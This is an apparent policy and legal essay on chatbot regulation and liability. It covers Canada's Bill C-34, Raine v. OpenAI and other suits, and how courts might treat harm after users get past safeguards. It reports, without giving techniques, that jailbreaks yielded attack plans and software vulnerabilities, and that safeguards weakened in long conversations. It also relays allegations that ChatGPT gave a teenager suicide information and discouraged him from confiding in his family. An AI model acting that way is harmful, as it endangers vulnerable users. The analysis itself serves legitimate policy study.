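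They chose to measure harmful answers because they think competition already discourages excessive caution. A user who gets too many refusals can switch to another chatbot, while a company rarely loses a customer because its chatbot harmed someone. This describes an unregulated market well, but a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would change that market. If every large chatbot faced the same penalty, a frustrated user might not find a less cautious one to switch to.

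Bill C-34 gives social media companies more protection from pressure to block too much than it gives chatbot companies. When the Commission judges a social network's measures against harmful content, it must consider their effectiveness, the network's size and the company's technical and financial capacity. Under the bill, a network also need not adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The section on harmful content from chatbots contains neither provision. The Commission must take freedom of expression into account when it writes regulations and guidelines, but a cautious company may block far more than they require.

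Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation, which is campaigning against the bill, argues in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* (2026) that the bill would censor chatbots' answers on sensitive topics. He objects especially to its definition of hatred, which omits the word "extreme", although Canadian courts have limited hatred to "extreme" detestation and vilification. The bill excludes content that merely offends or expresses dislike. But he is right that a company would have to apply a difficult legal concept to millions of conversations, and its automated filters are unlikely to do this as carefully as a judge.

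Parliament could reduce the problem by copying the social media provisions into the chatbot section. It could also look at Australia's draft online safety law, which limits a company's duties to what is "reasonably practicable". According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, companies would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against a measure's cost and its effect on privacy. Parliament could also focus on illegal content, as the UK does, so that companies would not have to suppress lawful answers. Under any of these limits, the regulator would still need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

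### Reading users' conversations

Bill C-34 does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but this makes less difference for chatbots than it seems to. A company can't interrupt a user who threatens to kill someone unless software checks what users write, and the company will probably check the chatbot's answers as well to show that its measures work.

Automated checks intrude less than human ones, but some cases will reach employees. OpenAI's systems had flagged the ChatGPT conversations of an 18-year-old who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Steel and colleagues write that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for reporting, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized.

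The bill would require the Commission to write guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. A common threshold would be better than leaving each company to choose its own. But if companies fear blame for the next attack, they may report novelists, people in distress and researchers testing for jailbreaks. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation to make social media services* (2026) promises transparency about companies' thresholds. Companies would also have to tell the regulator, in their safety plans, how many reports they made to the police. It would help to know how many of those reports were mistaken.

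### Weapons and hacking

Rules about a chatbot's output work much better for content that is harmful whoever asked for it, such as a fake nude image of a real person, than for content whose danger depends on who has it and why. Code that exploits a software flaw, for example, may be dangerous or useful, and so may instructions for growing a virus.

Bill C-34's definition of terrorism content includes training or expertise that helps someone commit a terrorist act. It could cover the attack plans that GAO's investigators obtained, if the conversations revealed a political, religious or ideological purpose. It doesn't clearly cover help with a poison when the user who jailbreaks the chatbot gives no reason or wants to kill a relative for money. Plain instructions don't clearly fall under incitement either, because that category requires content that actively encourages or threatens violence.

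Hacking fits the definition of harmful content even less well. Someone who uses a jailbroken chatbot to write ransomware for profit would usually have no political purpose, and the code doesn't encourage violence. The software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 would not count as harmful content either. A law limited to illegal content has a similar weakness, because a description of a vulnerability or a page of virology is generally not illegal in itself.

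Canada could extend the bill without a new statute, because the bill lets regulations add types of harmful chatbot behavior. Officials could add expert-level help with biological weapons, for example, but they would then have to distinguish it from help with ordinary vaccine research. If they added hacking, they would have to distinguish attacks from routine security work. Developers already make these judgments when they train their classifiers. Rules about safeguards, like those in the EU, are a better fit for biological weapons and hacking, but they do little about a fake nude image or a message written to humiliate a child.

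## Raine v. OpenAI: who answers for harm after a user gets past the safeguards

Canada's bill would let a regulator fine the company behind a harmful chatbot, but the fine would not compensate the people harmed. In the United States, injured people or their families can already sue for compensation under general liability law, even though no statute mentions jailbreaks.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI answered that Adam had violated its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's protections. The court may therefore have to decide how much responsibility a company bears for harm after a user gets around its safeguards.

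### The claims and the answer

The Raines accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's litigation tracker *Artificial Intelligence*. They say ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their original complaint called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

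The family's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, alleges that OpenAI's software could recognize a user in crisis and end the conversation, as ChatGPT already did when users asked for copyrighted text. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required the model to refuse requests about self-harm outright. Later guidelines required it to take extra care but also to assume that users had good intentions. The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a day before a Google event.

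According to TIME, the family's lawyers say the amendment changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025).

In its court reply on November 25, 2025, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Adam had also told ChatGPT that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats.

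In the filing, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI also blames the harm on "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI's terms prohibit users from using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm and from bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TechCrunch that OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, and that it faulted Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to behave.

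The complaint suggests a more technical reply, that the safeguards weakened during ordinary use. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, the model got a perfect score with single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If the family is right, Adam may not have needed what a security researcher would call a jailbreak.

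No jury has weighed these accounts, and the Raines' case was still pending in December 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped their suit with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and the Raines had opposed it. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected more cases to join. Lawyers filed four more cases in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

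### Four ideas from liability law

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The person suing must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the harm.

A design defect claim looks at the product instead of the company's conduct. In California, the person suing can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused the harm. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is strict liability, so even a careful company can lose. But strict liability generally covers products and not services or ideas, so lawyers argue over whether a chatbot is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that if chatbots are products, they fall under a well-developed body of law that some people call "highly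 punitive".

A manufacturer also has to plan for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though its maker intended it for sitting. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defense only if the company proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce what the company pays. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the company might owe $7 million.

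An intervening cause is an event that follows the defendant's mistake and contributes to the harm. If it is extraordinary enough, it ends the defendant's responsibility. Courts have traditionally tended to treat suicide this way, with exceptions, and they often treat a stranger's deliberate crime the same way unless the defendant should have expected it. The argument that suicide was an intervening cause may be OpenAI's best in the Raine case. A developer would probably make a similar argument if a criminal used a jailbreak to attack a hospital's network, but it would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because it built its safeguards to stop criminals from doing that.

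The Raines must also show that ChatGPT made a difference, a question similar to that of capability gain in the industry's severity scales. OpenAI says Adam had obtained information about suicide elsewhere. That would matter a great deal if the case were only about information, but it matters less to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and drew him away from his family, because a website that lists facts doesn't do those things.

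### When a bypass becomes foreseeable

OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and its terms forbid users from bypassing its protections. Companies usually forbid only what they can imagine someone doing, so in a general sense, frontier developers already foresee that users will get past their safeguards.

Harm that follows a bypass of the safeguards cannot be enough on its own for liability in negligence, because developers would then have to pay for every harmful use of a model that nobody knows how to make fully resistant to jailbreaks. A jury also has to find that a reasonable company would have done more, and that depends on how the user got past the safeguards.

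Under a well-known test proposed by the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose that a bypass known to one researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If a filter that removed the danger cost $5 million a year, including the value lost by blocking harmless requests, a reasonable company might decide against it. Then somebody posts the technique online, it works nearly every time, and the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 50. The expected loss is now $20 million a year, and the same filter is clearly worth its cost.

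These numbers are invented, and no jury would have such precise ones, but they show why publicity and repeatability matter. A bypass that anyone can repeat is more likely to cause harm and easier to fix. Once thousands of people have used it, the company can't plausibly call the next user extraordinary. The developer would have a much better defense if the user had spent weeks inventing a technique nobody had seen.

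Liability also depends on what a company knew, or should have known, when the harm occurred. OpenAI published its statement about long conversations four months after Adam's death. It wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could weaken, which suggests it knew earlier but gives no date. The 73.5% score also became public that August. The Raines would have a much stronger case if internal records showed that OpenAI's staff had seen the same weakness before April. The score is only rough evidence, since the test conversations may have been harder than ordinary ones.

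OpenAI's strongest fact is that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help at least 100 times, but this also helps his parents. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, Bloomberg Government reports. A jury could conclude that the safeguard kept working until a determined user defeated it, or that OpenAI let the conversation continue even though its systems had detected the danger hundreds of times.

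The argument about terms of use is weaker. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and a contract with a user does not bind other people whom the user harms. Another of the grouped cases concerns one such person, Suzanne Adams, who took no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

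Soelberg's estate filed its own suit in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

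### The danger of keeping records

If knowledge of a bypass makes a developer easier to sue, some developers may prefer not to know. A company that invites reports of jailbreaks might receive 400 in a year and fix 380 before somebody uses one of the other 20 to hurt people. The victims' lawyers would then get the original report and every email about it during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence. A company that accepts no reports would have no such file.

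The second company could still be liable, because negligence also covers dangers it should have known about. It would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about a technique that had been on public forums for months. Skipping tests that its competitors run would also weaken its defense, as the Raines' allegations about the one-week review suggest. But it has a real advantage over the first company if only a private researcher knew the technique. Punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, usually require proof that a company consciously disregarded a danger. A written report can therefore help a plaintiff win and increase the damages the company has to pay.

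In most American courts, a victim can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. California does not apply this rule to strict liability claims, so a jury there might hear that a developer strengthened its safeguards after someone died. The rule also does not exclude reports written before the accident, which matter most for a known jailbreak.

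### Three ways to change the rules

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or limit a developer's liability. Congress has not passed the bill. If it did, developers could no longer argue that a chatbot falls outside product law, and a defense based on terms of use would be much weaker. A jury would still have to decide whether a particular bypass of the safeguards was foreseeable and whether the developer could reasonably have done more.

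Illinois's SB 3444 would have moved the law in the opposite direction. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies supported the Illinois law on safety plans and audits, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about liability, not disclosure.

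SB 3444 would not have affected a case like the Raines', because one death is far below its threshold. It would have mattered if a jailbroken model had helped someone release a pathogen. A developer that was merely careless would have been protected, while one that had left a reported jailbreak open for months might have been reckless and so lost its protection. The bill would therefore have rewarded developers for not learning about jailbreaks. Holding a company responsible for one death but not for a hundred is also strange, though supporters could reply that a single verdict for a hundred deaths might bankrupt a developer.

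A better approach would be to give developers a defense if they had tested the model by a recognized method, accepted outside reports and contained the bypass within a deadline based on its severity. Courts would then presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise, and would not award punitive damages. Victims could still claim their actual losses if the design was defective.

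Under this rule, the company with 400 reports would usually be better off than the one with none, because it could use its records to show when each report arrived and what engineers did about it. Even for the 20 jailbreaks it hadn't fixed, it could cite temporary protections such as a filter or closer monitoring.

Such a defense could also become a formality. A developer might hire an undemanding tester, close reports without reading them properly and give the court records that looked complete. Judges would need to check whether anyone had retested the bypass after the repair, including with reworded versions of it. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used this defense against the Raines. If GPT-4o's testing was as rushed as they allege, the company would not have met the first condition.

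### Safety promises as consumer deception

State officials are suing on grounds that avoid most of the dispute over what caused the harm. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that it made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, particularly to parents. The states point out in their complaints that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to circumvent, Bernard and Hendrix write. They also object to the company's descriptions of its product as trustworthy and reliable, and Iowa has added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June, relying partly on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

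In a deception case, an attorney general generally has to prove that a company's statement was likely to mislead customers, but not that the statement caused a particular death. A user's decision to bypass the safeguards is no defense, because the ease of bypassing them is part of what made the statement misleading.

Suppose a developer announces on May 1 that 1,000 hours of testing revealed no universal jailbreak, but a researcher had sent the developer a working one on April 20. The announcement may be true of the testing and still deceive customers about the product. A developer would have a similar problem if it advertised a perfect score on single questions while knowing that the score fell to 73.5% in longer conversations.

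Specific claims like these are the easiest to check, while courts often dismiss vague praise such as "trustworthy" as sales talk that no sensible customer relies on. Companies may therefore respond to these suits by publishing fewer figures, leaving customers less informed about how well the safeguards work. A duty to publish test results would prevent this. Deception suits also do little for grieving families, because they mainly produce penalties and court orders to change a company's behavior.

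### The free-speech defense

AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. Courts rarely hold publishers liable for harm that readers do after reading a book. If a chatbot's answers had the same protection, many liability claims would fail even if the bypass was well known.

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida rejected the company's First Amendment argument and let most of the claims proceed. The case was at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she said only that she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She allowed the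 product claims where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

That distinction would help someone suing over a known jailbreak. They could argue that the developer left a failed safeguard unrepaired, much as they would argue about a faulty brake. The developer could answer that the safeguard exists only to control what the chatbot says, so a court that orders a better one is ordering different speech. This answer has some force for opinions or fiction, but much less for code that breaks into a particular company's network, because the harm comes from what the code does.

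A free-speech defense is weaker against deception suits, which concern what the company told its customers, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. The Florida ruling does not bind the California judge who will hear the Raines' case. No appeals court will review the Florida ruling, because Garcia and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026.
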